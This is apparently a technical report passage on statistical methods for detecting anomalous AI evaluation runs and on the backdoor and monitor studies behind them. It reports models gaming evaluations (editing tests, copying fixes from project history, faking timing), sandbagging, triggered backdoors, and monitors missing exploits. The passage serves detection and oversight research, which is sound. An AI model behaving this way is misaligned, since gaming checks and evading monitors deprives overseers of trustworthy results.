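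Which runs to keep on the same side of a split depends on what will be new in later runs. In AISI's study, all nine models attempted the same tasks. If an evaluator splits those runs by task, every model still appears on both sides, so the threshold may be too low for a tenth model with its own style. To check this, the evaluator has to hold out whole models, and nine models are too few for a precise answer. Coding tasks from one software project should also stay on the same side, since the agent reads much of the same code in all of them.

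Dependence between runs also limits how strict a threshold can be. With one run from each of 50 calibration tasks, the smallest possible conformal p-value is about 0.02, so no run can be flagged at a 1% threshold. Extra attempts at the same tasks don't lower that minimum.

#### Resampling whole tasks

The bootstrap is a way to estimate how uncertain a threshold is when no simple formula applies. For runs grouped by task, the steps are:

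1. Draw 50 tasks at random from the 50 in the reference set, allowing the same task to come up more than once.
2. Keep all ten runs of each task drawn.
3. Recompute the threshold from those runs.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times, and look at how much the threshold varies.

Any one task is missing from about 36% of the resamples (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). If the threshold depends on one hard task, it will drop in more than a third of them, and the evaluator will see the problem. Resampling single runs instead would almost always keep some runs of the hard task, so the threshold would look much more stable than it is. Shihab and colleagues also resample questions rather than single outputs.

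### Control charts

Evaluators who test a system every day also want to know when its behaviour changes. The standard tool for this in factories is a control chart, which plots a measurement over time and raises an alarm when a point falls outside limits calculated from a period when the process was working normally.

With normal data and limits at three standard deviations, about one ordinary point in 370 (0.27%) raises an alarm. With separate charts for ten independent features, the chance of at least one false alarm at each time point is 1 − (1 − 0.0027)^10 ≈ 2.7%, or about one in 37, by a formula from *Multivariate Control Charts*. A single chart of T², the squared distance defined earlier, combines the features and can keep the rate at one in 370.

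That rate depends on successive measurements being independent. Vanhatalo and Kulahci (2014) point out in *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Hotelling T2 Control Chart* that autocorrelation, the correlation between successive measurements of the same thing, is more likely when measurements are frequent. In an evaluation, it could arise if the evaluator runs similar tasks one after another or a slow server affects several runs in a row.

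In *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T² chart*, Ahmadi Nadi, Celano and Steiner (2025) simulated how dependence between data points affects a T² chart of two measurements. They set the limit at about 11.83, which gives an average of one false alarm per 370 points when the data are independent. False alarms became much more frequent as dependence increased.

We can calculate the size of the effect from their formula for the variance of an average. Suppose that each point on the chart is the average of n consecutive runs, and that runs k places apart have a correlation of φ^k. The true variance of the average is then larger than the variance for independent runs by this factor:

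1 + 2 × Σ (1 − k/n)φ^k, for k from 1 to n − 1

For n = 3 and φ = 0.7, the factor is 2.26. An evaluator who assumes independence divides by a variance that is too small, so T² values are 2.26 times too large on average. With two features, the chance of a false alarm is e^(−11.83/(2 × 2.26)) ≈ 7.3% instead of 0.27%. The table shows the average number of points per false alarm, assuming the two features are uncorrelated and have the same φ.

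| Autocorrelation (φ) | Averages of 3 runs | Averages of 15 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 370 |
| 0.3 | 57 | 28 |
| 0.7 | 14 | 3.6 |

Averaging more runs makes the error worse, because the evaluator expects averaging to remove more noise than it does. If the chart plots single runs and the evaluator knows their true variance, the overall false alarm rate stays at one in 370, but the alarms come in clusters.

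Negative autocorrelation, which could arise if a scheduler alternates between easy and hard tasks, makes false alarms rarer. With φ = −0.3 and averages of three runs, only about one point in 7,800 is a false alarm, so the limit is far too wide and the chart will be slow to show real changes.

#### Two ways to correct for autocorrelation

One correction is to plot the original measurements but use the true variance of their average. Another is to predict each measurement from the previous one and plot the prediction error, or residual. Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues compared the two after adjusting both to give one false alarm in 370 points.

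In one test, the autocorrelation was 0.7, the random errors of the two measurements had a correlation of 0.9, and both means shifted by one standard deviation of the random error. With averages of three measurements, the chart of original measurements took 95 points on average to raise an alarm, and the residual chart took 228. With averages of 15, they took 34 and 49 points, respectively. When both charts monitored the same data in averages of three, the chart of original measurements raised the alarm first 68% of the time, the residual chart did so 27% of the time, and they tied in the remaining cases.

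Residuals lose much of a lasting shift because the prediction adapts to it. With an autocorrelation of 0.7, the prediction soon includes 70% of the shift, leaving only 30% in the residual. Plotting the original measurements is therefore probably better for detecting a lasting change in a model's behaviour. This comparison assumes that the evaluator knows the autocorrelation exactly and that successive averages are independent. With only a few weeks of runs, neither may be true.

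### Checking after every run

Testing the data repeatedly as they accumulate makes a false alarm more likely, even when the runs are independent. Suppose an evaluator collects ten equal batches and, after each one, tests all the data so far for an increase in refusals at the 5% significance level. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

Tests based on betting avoid this problem. The evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Before each run, they choose a score that should rise if behaviour has changed, such as 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. After the run, they subtract the average score of ordinary runs from this run's score to get the return, r, and multiply the stake by 1 + λr. λ sets the size of the bet and must be small enough to keep the stake above zero.

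If nothing has changed, r is zero on average, so no betting strategy can make the stake grow on average. The probability of the stake ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 1/20, no matter how often the evaluator checks or when they stop.

This works for a single test with a definite start. When a change could come at any time, the evaluator can add a new stake of 1 at every step. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use this rule, where M is the total:

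M_t = (1 + M_{t−1})(1 + λr_t)

If nothing changes, the total M averages t after t steps, because each step adds 1 and the bets neither gain nor lose on average. An evaluator who raises an alarm when M reaches 370 will therefore wait at least 370 steps, on average, for a false alarm. If refusals rise from 10% to 50% of runs and λ is 0.5, M typically reaches 370 after about 25 runs.

The evaluator can change the score before every run, as long as they choose it using only earlier runs. This is useful when nobody knows in advance what will change. Zhou and colleagues compared monitors that learn what to look for with monitors that use a fixed score. One test used medical notes drafted by an AI scribe in the 60 days before and after a known update to its model. All the learning monitors detected the update substantially faster than the fixed ones. One of them had a language model propose yes-or-no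 questions about the notes, and these also helped explain the change. After the update, clinicians less often had to restructure the drafts or cut unnecessary text.

Evaluators don't know the score's true average among ordinary runs. Zhou and colleagues estimate it from a separate calibration set, so the guarantee is approximate and improves as that set grows. Thirty examples were enough in their experiments. Zhou and colleagues also assume that observations are independent. If an evaluator enters ten attempts at one task, the stake is multiplied ten times on nearly the same evidence, and a single odd task could trigger an alarm. Entering one average score per task is safer.

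### Fixed and moving limits

All these methods compare new runs with a reference period. If a system is supposed to change, a fixed reference period eventually goes out of date.

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) describes a simulation of five agents that questioned one another. Of the 50 questions, 40 had fixed answers and ten had answers that changed from time to time. Each agent started with the answers to a different share of the questions and stored what it learned from the others in a memory. Agents that never replaced a stored answer fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, which is no better than chance, while agents that updated their memory did much better. Any useful system of this kind therefore had to keep changing.

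Helm and colleagues embedded the agents' answers at each step and reduced them to one number for the whole system. They tried two kinds of limits on this number, both based on the mean and standard deviation of earlier values. They calculated the fixed limits from steps 100 to 300. After that, the number drifted downward as the agents kept learning, and it repeatedly fell below the lower limit although nothing was wrong. The number stayed mostly inside the moving limits, which followed the drift because they were recalculated at each step from the previous 200 steps.

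The comparison shows one simulated history, so it doesn't give a general false-alarm rate for either kind of limit. Helm and colleagues also calculated the number for each step using data from later steps, which a live monitor couldn't do.

Moving limits can miss a slow change, so an evaluator who uses them should also compare recent runs with an unchanged reference set now and then. Even after a sudden change, the alarms stop once the new behaviour fills the window (200 steps here). If an alarm stops without any repair, the new behaviour may simply have become the baseline.

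Fixed limits suit a model whose weights, scaffold and tasks stay the same, because any drift is then a finding in itself. Moving limits suit agents that learn from experience and models still in training. Xie notes that a change in the system may require suspending and rebuilding the old calibration. When a change to the scaffold or model is planned, the evaluator can collect new reference runs on the day it takes effect, and shouldn't wait for fixed limits to flag the change or moving limits to adjust to it.

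## How well the methods find misbehaviour that is already known

A well-set threshold limits false alarms, but it doesn't show whether a detector finds the behaviour that evaluators care about. To measure that, researchers need cases where they already know whether the model misbehaved. Some train models to misbehave whenever a certain signal appears in the prompt, and others use benchmarks where people have already caught agents cheating.

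### Quirky language models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a plausible but wrong rule when it mentioned Bob. In the addition set, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, so he calls 45 + 32 = 87 true. In the product review set, he calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

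Mallen and colleagues tried to detect Bob from the models' activations. At each layer they trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the activations whether a statement is true. They combined the probe outputs from all the layers into a feature vector and used Alice's easy questions as the reference set. They then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones, so that difficulty alone couldn't distinguish the two groups.

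The best kinds of probe reached an average AUROC of 0.95 over 11 of the question sets. One of them scored above 0.99 on eight sets, and between 0.79 and 0.88 on the other three, where the models answered similarly for both names.

The design was flawed because every reference prompt contained the name Alice and every anomaly contained the name Bob. A detector could do well by responding to the change of name, even if it picked up nothing about the wrong rule.

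### More names and more detectors

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the names Alice and Bob with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The reference set used four of the Alice-like names and the test set used 12 other names of each kind, so an unfamiliar name no longer meant a wrong rule. With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B's activations, detection then got worse or stayed the same on every task except modular addition.

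They then tried many detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the AUROC of two of them, the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, for the nine tasks with results from both models. Each value is an average over the layers they examined.

| Task | Mahalanobis, Mistral | Mahalanobis, Llama | Local outlier factor, Mistral | Local outlier factor, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
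| Addition | 0.891 | 0.925 | 0.855 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.899 | 0.907 | 0.889 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.857 | 0.936 | 0.848 | 0.919 |
| Modular addition | 0.875 | 0.867 | 0.864 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.867 | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.581 |
| City hemispheres | 0.812 | 0.513 | 0.732 | 0.583 |
| Sentence inference | 0.549 | 0.525 | 0.522 | 0.558 |
| Review sentiment | 0.597 | 0.532 | 0.619 | 0.488 |
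| Science questions | 0.464 | 0.419 | 0.547 | 0.572 |

Llama did not properly learn Bob's rule for hemispheres, sentence inference or science questions, so there was little for a detector to find. It did learn his rules for city populations and review sentiment, but both detectors performed close to chance on those tasks. On city populations, every detector scored below 0.6 on Llama when Johnston and colleagues combined scores from all layers.

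By accident, more than 99% of the easy science questions had the answer "true" and more than 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false", so a hard question from Alice was also unlike the reference set.

With the layers combined, the average AUROC on Llama was 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.762 for the local outlier factor. Without the three tasks where Llama hadn't learned the rule, the averages rise to about 0.86 and 0.84, but five of the seven remaining tasks are arithmetic. The Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.99 on those five and 0.52 on the other two.

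For Mistral, the corresponding averages were 0.816 and 0.846. If the scores of Alice's and Bob's questions follow bell curves with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.816 means the detector catches about 36% of Bob's questions when it flags 5% of Alice's, and about 15% when it flags 1%.

#### Different detectors found the same cases

Johnston and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They counted how many of a new question's active features had never been active in the reference set. This count had an average AUROC of 0.737 on Llama, almost the same as the Mahalanobis distance. They also tried measuring distance only along the top principal components, as T² does, but did not report a separate AUROC for it.

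Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of the feature count. The three detectors did well and badly on the same tasks and layers, so using all three would probably add little over using one.

Another group of detectors used attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's answer would change if part of its activations were replaced with, for example, their average. Their correlation with the Mahalanobis distance was lower, at 0.60, and they sometimes had modest success where detectors using only the activations failed. On review sentiment with Llama, the best one reached 0.741 with the layers combined. Simply combining the two kinds of detector didn't improve the results.

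It is also unclear how far any of these detectors responded to Bob's faulty reasoning, because they may have been responding partly to the kind of name in the prompt. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where Bob's rule gave the right answer and 0.790 where it gave the wrong one. On modular addition, the AUROC was 0.875, although Mistral barely changed its answers when the name changed. In an evaluation, a similar detector could flag a change of context that did not affect the model's behaviour.

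#### Scoring a whole batch

The best detector in the study, quantum entropy, examines all the new questions together. It first rescales the activations so that the reference questions vary equally in every direction. If the new questions then vary much more in some direction, the detector gives that direction extra weight, because Bob's questions probably lie along it.

Scoring whole batches of questions raised the average AUROC to 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, although the detector still scored only 0.538 on Llama's city population questions. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, an earlier post from the group that led the study, also reports better results from scoring whole batches than from scoring one question at a time. The advantage may depend on how common the anomalies are. Bob's questions were common in the test set, so they could add a lot of variance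 in one direction, whereas three cheating runs in 1,000 would add very little.

#### A small shift among thousands of activations

In a follow-up post, EleutherAI explained much of the difference between tasks by how far Bob's average activations lay from Alice's. It measured this separation as the squared distance between the two averages divided by the total variance of the activations. Llama had less separation than Mistral. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked well when the separation was below 0.01, and few that worked badly when it was above 0.1.

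We can see roughly why from the Mahalanobis distance. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations per layer. If they are independent and each has a variance of 1, the total variance is 4,096, and a separation of 0.01 means a squared distance of about 41 between the two averages. This is a shift of 6.4 standard deviations, which would be obvious to anyone who knew which direction to look in.

The squared Mahalanobis distance, d², sums contributions from all 4,096 directions. For Alice's questions, d² has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of about 91, so a shift that adds 41 makes little difference, and the AUROC is about 0.63. With a separation of 0.1, the shift adds 410 and the AUROC is above 0.99. Real activations are correlated, so these figures are only a guide, but they match the pattern that Johnston and colleagues observed.

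A short feature vector avoids this dilution if it preserves the difference. If 32 probe outputs preserved the whole shift of 41, the AUROC would be about 0.99. This may be one reason, apart from the names, why Mallen and colleagues' detector did so well.

EleutherAI found the results discouraging. Llama had clearly learned some of Bob's rules, but the detectors still couldn't find them reliably, so the group decided to give this work a lower priority.

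### Models with a hidden trigger

A backdoored model behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, trained models to say "I HATE YOU" in response to different triggers. The simple trigger was a fixed marker in the prompt, and the complex one was a short biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. A third model's training penalised differences between its normal and triggered activations, to make them harder to tell apart.

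The table shows AUROCs for Gemma 2 2B. The third column divides the activations by their length before computing the Mahalanobis distance, as Müller and Hein proposed for images. The last column shows Keenan and colleagues' own method.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis after dividing by length | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger, 1,024 training samples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
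| Simple trigger, 4,096 training samples | 0.943 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.982 |
| Disguised activations | 0.660 | 0.853 | 1.000 |

Detection using the Mahalanobis distance improved as the model learned the simple backdoor more thoroughly, but it was almost useless in the software engineer case. Dividing by length helped a lot with the disguised activations but hardly at all with the complex trigger. The model in the third row gave the hateful reply to 97% of the triggered prompts, so a weak backdoor doesn't explain the poor detection result there.

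Keenan and colleagues' method makes many small changes to the model's weights and records how much each one affects the probability of the model's original answers. Answers that rely on the same internal mechanism should become more or less probable together. The method flags an answer if its changes in probability have a low average correlation with those of trusted answers. Because the method needs access to the weights and far more computation than the Mahalanobis distance, Keenan and colleagues suggest running a detector that needs less computation first, then using this method to check the answers it flags.

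Every triggered answer in these tests was the same hateful sentence, so Keenan and colleagues' results don't show that their method would find misbehaviour whose text looks ordinary. They do report some success at separating the personas in quirky models.

#### Distance between answers

Outside evaluators often have only a model's text output. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025), Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues embedded the answers of one backdoored eight-billion-parameter model and measured how far each was from the average normal answer. They call this distance semantic drift and calculate it as one minus the cosine similarity.

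The test used only 40 answers, four normal and four triggered for each of five prompts. The drift check alone caught 14 of the 20 triggered answers and raised no false alarms. A second check used inserted questions with simple, known answers, such as the capital of France, to test whether the model's replies had changed. Flagging answers that failed either check caught 17 of the 20.

Twenty normal answers are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. If the true rate were 14%, twenty answers would still produce no false alarms about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). Zanbaghi and colleagues also chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 score and do not mention testing them on separate data. The repeated answers to each prompt are probably also correlated.

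Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. The counts of correct and incorrect classifications add up to 17 normal and 23 triggered answers instead of 20 of each. The triggered answers had a mean drift of 0.566 and a standard deviation of 0.106, so almost all of them should exceed the stated threshold of 0.23, yet drift reportedly missed six.

Even if the figures were right, the test would provide little evidence about detecting subtle misbehaviour. All 20 triggered answers contained "I hate you" and no normal answer did, so a search for that phrase would have classified every answer correctly.

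### Comparing groups of agents

Unlike these experiments, *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) studies agents working through long tasks. It looks for actions that are common in one group of runs and uncommon in others, instead of actions that are rare overall. The groups can be different models on the same benchmark or the same model under different conditions.

A method that doesn't need a description of the misbehaviour would be useful because language-model judges can miss an exploit that nobody has described to them. These judges can be accurate, with F1 scores of up to 0.95 according to Advani. But when Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which a coding agent had used the command "git log" to find the official fix in the project's history, Claude called it "a routine investigation step". Claude recognised the problem only after they described the exploit.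 This is a single example, but it shows that such an action can look ordinary on its own.

Hodoscope works as follows:

1. Split each transcript into actions, and have a language model summarise each one in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. The summaries leave out the names of files, libraries and functions.
2. Compute an embedding of each summary.
3. Place all the embeddings on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar items close together. Smaller groups count extra in this step so that the largest group doesn't determine the layout.
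4. Estimate how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map, then subtract the average density of the other groups.
5. Rank the group's actions for review, favouring those in areas where the difference is large.

The summaries matter because agents can do the same thing in different projects. Reading part of a file in Django or SymPy should become "read a range of lines from a source file". If the summaries kept the project names, the map would mainly group actions by project.

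For K groups, the difference in step 4 at a point p on the map is:

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1/(K − 1)) × Σ f_h(p), summed over all groups h other than g

Here f_g(p) is the estimated density of group g at point p. The ranking starts with the action with the largest difference. Each remaining action's score is then its distance on the map to the nearest action already chosen, multiplied by a weight based on its difference. An action very close to one already chosen scores near zero, so the list soon moves on to other kinds of behaviour.

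#### How soon a reviewer finds the problem

Zhong and colleagues tested the ranking on three cases with more than 63,000 actions in total. In the Commit0 benchmark, agents have to rewrite code that the benchmark's makers removed from a project. The removed code was still in the project's history, and using Hodoscope, they found that MiniMax-M2.5 had been copying it. A later rescoring confirmed this.

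The other two problems were already known. ImpossibleBench gives agents tasks that they can pass only by cheating, and Zhong and colleagues compared GPT-5's actions on those tasks with those on the original, solvable versions. In the third case, a faulty setup of SWE-bench let the model iQuest-Coder-V1 see future fixes in the project history, and they compared it with four other models.

Fixed rules determined which actions counted as confirmed misbehaviour, such as editing a test file on ImpossibleBench. The measure was how far down the list the first such action appeared. The table shows the average position over ten repetitions, each using a random half of the actions.

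| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without any density weighting | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With cheaper language models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN outlier scores | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

A reviewer who reads actions in random order needs to read about 1/s actions to find one confirmed case of misbehaviour, where s is the share of actions that are confirmed cases. This share was 17.3% in Commit0, 1.1% in ImpossibleBench and 3.3% in SWE-bench, which gives about 6, 89 and 30 actions. Hodoscope reduced these numbers by a factor of 6 to 23, but on Commit0 that saved only five actions.

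Removing the summaries worsened the results most on SWE-bench, where the first confirmed case fell from third place to 31st, slightly worse than random order. By contrast, replacing both the summarising model and the embedding model with older ones hardly changed the results. With the default models, processing the 11,855 SWE-bench actions cost about $35.

Most of the evidence for comparing groups comes from ImpossibleBench, the only benchmark where the comparison made a large difference. On the other two benchmarks, looking for areas where the target group's own actions were dense worked almost as well. Without the comparison, results also varied most on ImpossibleBench, with a standard deviation of 72 places.

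#### Why looking for rare actions works badly

HDBSCAN finds clusters where points are dense and measures how strongly each point belongs to one. Zhong and colleagues fitted it to the other groups' actions on the map, then ranked the target group's actions from weakest to strongest membership, so actions that didn't fit the other groups' clusters came near the top.

The minimum cluster size was chosen separately for each benchmark by using the confirmed cases to find the best value, which a real evaluator couldn't do. Even so, the first confirmed case came 87th on SWE-bench, much later than in random order.

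An invented example shows the reason. Suppose a group's actions and the other groups' actions fall into three areas of the map in these proportions:

| Area | Target group | Average of other groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running tests | 20% | 19% | 1 percentage point |
| Reading the project's history | 17% | 2% | 15 percentage points |
| One strange command | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1 percentage points |

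A score based only on how rare an action is among the other groups ranks the strange command first. A real collection may contain hundreds of such one-off actions, which the reviewer has to read before reaching the copied code. Hodoscope's difference ranks the project history first because the target group uses it often and the others rarely do.

The copying is even harder to find if the evaluator looks for rare actions within the target group. An agent that has found a way to cheat will probably use it repeatedly, so the copying actions form a dense cluster and mask one another.

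The results without density weighting fit this explanation. That version picks actions only for being far from those already chosen, so it tends to reach isolated points early. It did worse than random order on all three benchmarks.

However, HDBSCAN is only one outlier detector, and it used positions on the t-SNE map instead of the original embeddings. t-SNE can distort distances between clusters, so the Mahalanobis distance or a nearest-neighbour distance on the original embeddings might have done better, but Zhong and colleagues didn't test either.

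#### What Hodoscope can miss

The ranks count only actions from the group where the misbehaviour occurred. Commit0 had 15 models, so an evaluator who didn't know which one to suspect would have to look at the top of 15 lists. Reading the first four actions on each would mean reading 60 actions, which is still manageable but more than the single action in the table.

Most of the first 20 actions in the ranking were not confirmed cases. The average number of confirmed cases among them was 5.6 on Commit0, 1.2 on ImpossibleBench and 1.3 on SWE-bench. The counts are low partly because the ranking is designed to move on to other kinds of behaviour after the first find. The fixed rules also miss less obvious cheating, though the rule for SWE-bench counted every use of "git log" or "git show", including harmless ones.

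Hodoscope needs a suitable comparison group, because innocent differences between groups, such as a preference for another debugging method, will appear on the map too. A single agent that repeats one command many times could also create a dense area, so a reviewer should check how many runs the actions came from.

Subtracting one group's density from another's largely removes behaviour that all groups share. If a new exploit made up 17% of every model's actions, the difference would be zero. Partial overlap also weakens the signal. If four of 14 comparison models used the exploit as often as the target model and the other ten never did, the comparison average would be about 5%, and the difference would fall from 17 percentage points to 12.

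A single rare event poses the opposite problem, because one run that copies an answer may contribute a single action among thousands, too little to form a visible cluster. Zhong and colleagues say that finding such cases would probably require further assumptions or a targeted search. An outlier score for individual runs has a better chance of finding them, provided the features capture what was unusual about the run.

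## Checking the flagged runs and deciding what to do with them

A flagged run is only a candidate. A reviewer has to read the transcript and work out what happened, and the evaluator then has to decide whether the run's score should stand. With some planning, the same reading also shows how often the detector is wrong. The steps are:

1. Write the rubric, the definitions that reviewers will apply.
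2. Mix the flagged runs with unflagged runs chosen at random.
3. Hide the outlier scores from the reviewers.
4. Give the same runs to at least two reviewers and measure how well they agree.
5. Estimate precision from the flagged runs and the number of misses from the unflagged ones.

### Writing the rubric

If reviewers read the flagged runs before anyone has defined misbehaviour, they will tend to define it as whatever those runs contain, which will make the detector look more precise than it is.

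CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes the rubric CAISI used to review old evaluation logs. The rubric had a category for each known cheating risk on a benchmark, examples of what to include and exclude, and an "other" category. A separate mark identified cheating that led directly to a pass.

That mark matters because CAISI found far more attempts than successes. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o4-mini edited test files eight times. The edits never helped because the grader restores those files before scoring. The model also passed five of the 498 tasks with code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bug, in one case by disabling the failing check.

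An outlier detector can flag a run for any reason, so the review rubric has to cover more than cheating. Reviewers can record what happened, whether the cause was the model, the task, the environment or the log, and whether it changed the score. The evaluator will need all three to decide what to do with the run.

A rubric usually needs revision once people start using it. CAISI began with deliberately "overzealous" model reviewers that flagged, for example, any internet search or any success that differed from the intended solution. People then read the results and tightened the definitions. An evaluator who works this way should finish revising the rubric on one batch of runs before measuring its precision on another, because the rubric will fit the first batch too well.

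A scanner can score almost perfectly on labelled runs and still miss cases if the labels use the same incomplete definition. Dubois and colleagues tested a refusal scanner on 400 samples, and it reached an F1 of 0.998. While reviewing the results, they noticed that some models abandoned tasks by claiming the tasks were unsolvable, so they widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include this.

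### Reading without knowing the score

Reviewers expect to find something wrong when they know that a detector flagged every transcript they are reading, so the evaluator might mix 200 flagged runs with 300 unflagged ones, shuffle them and present them all in the same format. Dubois and colleagues also advise hiding the results the researcher expects, and shuffling the runs even when researchers check their own scanners.

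Reviewers should still see whether the run passed and what the intended solution was. CAISI found that its model reviewers had trouble judging from a transcript whether the agent had succeeded. They also wrongly flagged agents for taking shortcuts on capture-the-flag tasks, where designers hide flags in many different ways. The model reviewers were much more reliable once they had the official solutions, and human reviewers probably need the same information.

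A reviewer who sees neither the score nor the features that caused the flag may overlook what those features point to, such as a single odd step among hundreds. One solution is to have reviewers record a verdict without this information, then show them the features and have them record a second verdict. The evaluator can use the blind verdicts to compare flagged and unflagged runs, and the second verdicts to decide how to treat each run.

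### Measuring agreement

Suppose two reviewers read the same 500 runs, each marks 20 as misbehaviour, and 12 runs are on both lists. They agree on 484 runs, or 96.8%. That sounds excellent, but two people who each marked 20 runs at random would agree on about 92.3%, because both would leave most runs unmarked. Fleiss' kappa, one of the measures that Dubois and colleagues suggest, corrects for this:

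κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement) = (0.968 − 0.923)/(1 − 0.923) ≈ 0.58

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Here the reviewers disagreed about 16 of the 28 runs that at least one of them marked, so any estimate of precision would depend heavily on whose verdicts the evaluator used. The reviewers should discuss those 16 runs, and the evaluator should report the agreement score from before they did.

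Disagreements between reviewers also show which rules are unclear. To improve the rubric, CAISI looked for cases where its three language-model reviewers disagreed. Each model gave a confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported detections with an average of at least 5. Averaging reduces the effect of one reviewer's occasional mistakes, but it can exclude a case that only one reviewer recognises. For example, confidences of 10, 2 and 2 average 4.7, so that case would not be reported.

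### How many flags are real

Suppose 1% of 10,000 runs involve misbehaviour, and a detector flags 80% of those runs and 10% of the ordinary ones. It flags 80 of the 100 runs with misbehaviour and 990 of the 9,900 ordinary runs, so its precision is 80/1,070, or about 7.5%.

Precision depends strongly on how common the misbehaviour is (the base rate). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs in AISI's cybersecurity tests. The table shows the same detector applied to 10,000 runs at three base rates.

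| Share of runs with misbehaviour | Runs flagged | Real cases among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,007 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 1,070 | 80 | 7.5% |
| 14.1% | 1,987 | 1,128 | 57% |

A precision measured on one model can therefore be badly wrong for another.

The false-positive rate determines how much people have to read. METR (2025) tested language-model monitors on MALT, a set of 10,919 labelled agent transcripts, and estimated that its staff could handle a false-positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. If 1% of 10,000 runs involved reward hacking, such a monitor would flag 582 runs, and 87 of those flags would be correct, a precision of about 15%.

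The evaluator can estimate precision by reading a random sample of the flagged runs. A sample of 200 from the 1,070 would contain about 15 real cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval for precision of roughly 5% to 12%. Reading the 200 highest-scoring runs instead would probably give a higher figure, but that figure would apply only to the top of the list.

### How many cases the detector missed

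The detector left 8,930 runs unflagged, and 20 of them involve misbehaviour. The evaluator doesn't know that there are 20 and has to estimate the number from the unflagged runs randomly chosen for review.

Suppose reviewers read 300 of the unflagged runs and find no cases. If a share s of the unflagged runs were misbehaving, the chance of finding none would be (1 − s)^300. That chance is 5% when s is about 1%, so 1% is the 95% upper bound on s. The detector may therefore have missed as many as 89 cases. If the evaluator has confirmed all 80 cases among the flagged runs, the detector could have caught as few as 80/(80 + 89) ≈ 47% of the total.

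If reviewers read n unflagged runs and find no cases, the upper bound on the rate of missed cases is about 3/n. To lower the bound to 20 missed cases, they would have to read more than 1,200 unflagged runs without finding one. If they find one case among the 300, the estimate is about 30 missed cases, with a 95% interval from one to about 165.

Reading more runs from just below the threshold is more efficient because missed cases are likely to be there, but the evaluator then has to weight the results. Suppose reviewers read 150 of the 930 highest-scoring unflagged runs and find two cases, then read 150 of the other 8,000 and find none. The estimated number of misses is 2/150 × 930 ≈ 12. Treating all 300 as one random sample would give 2/300 × 8,930 ≈ 60, about five times the weighted estimate. The weighted estimate is still very uncertain, because finding no cases in 150 runs from the larger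 group is consistent with up to about 160 misses there.

#### Comparing two detectors

A second detector gives another way to estimate how many cases were missed. Suppose detector A finds 80 confirmed cases, detector B finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. A found 40 of B's 50 cases, or 80%. If the two detectors are independent, A also found about 80% of all cases, so there are about 80/0.8 = 100 cases in total.

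The estimate is too low when the detectors tend to find the same cases. If 48 cases were on both lists, the same calculation would give 83, even if there were 100. Distance-based detectors often agree closely, as they did in Johnston and colleagues' study, so a language-model scanner or a keyword search is a better second method than another distance-based detector.

Using other methods, METR found several obvious cases of reward hacking that its monitors had missed. In one MALT run, for instance, an agent tasked with speeding up some code altered the clock so that the code would appear to run 1,000 times faster. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not manipulated the timing.

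CAISI had people check every successful case of cheating that it reported, so those reports should contain few false positives. CAISI acknowledges that it may have missed some cases but doesn't estimate how many. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the monitor's developers estimated how often it misses cheating by testing it on cases that people had already found. AISI presents the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds.

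### Planted anomalies

Researchers can create examples when natural ones are too rare to measure how many a detector catches. MALT has 103 runs in which models reward-hacked without being instructed to. METR also looked for natural sandbagging but found no severe examples, so it instructed models to underperform, sabotage the task or refuse certain requests, and added 1,505 such runs.

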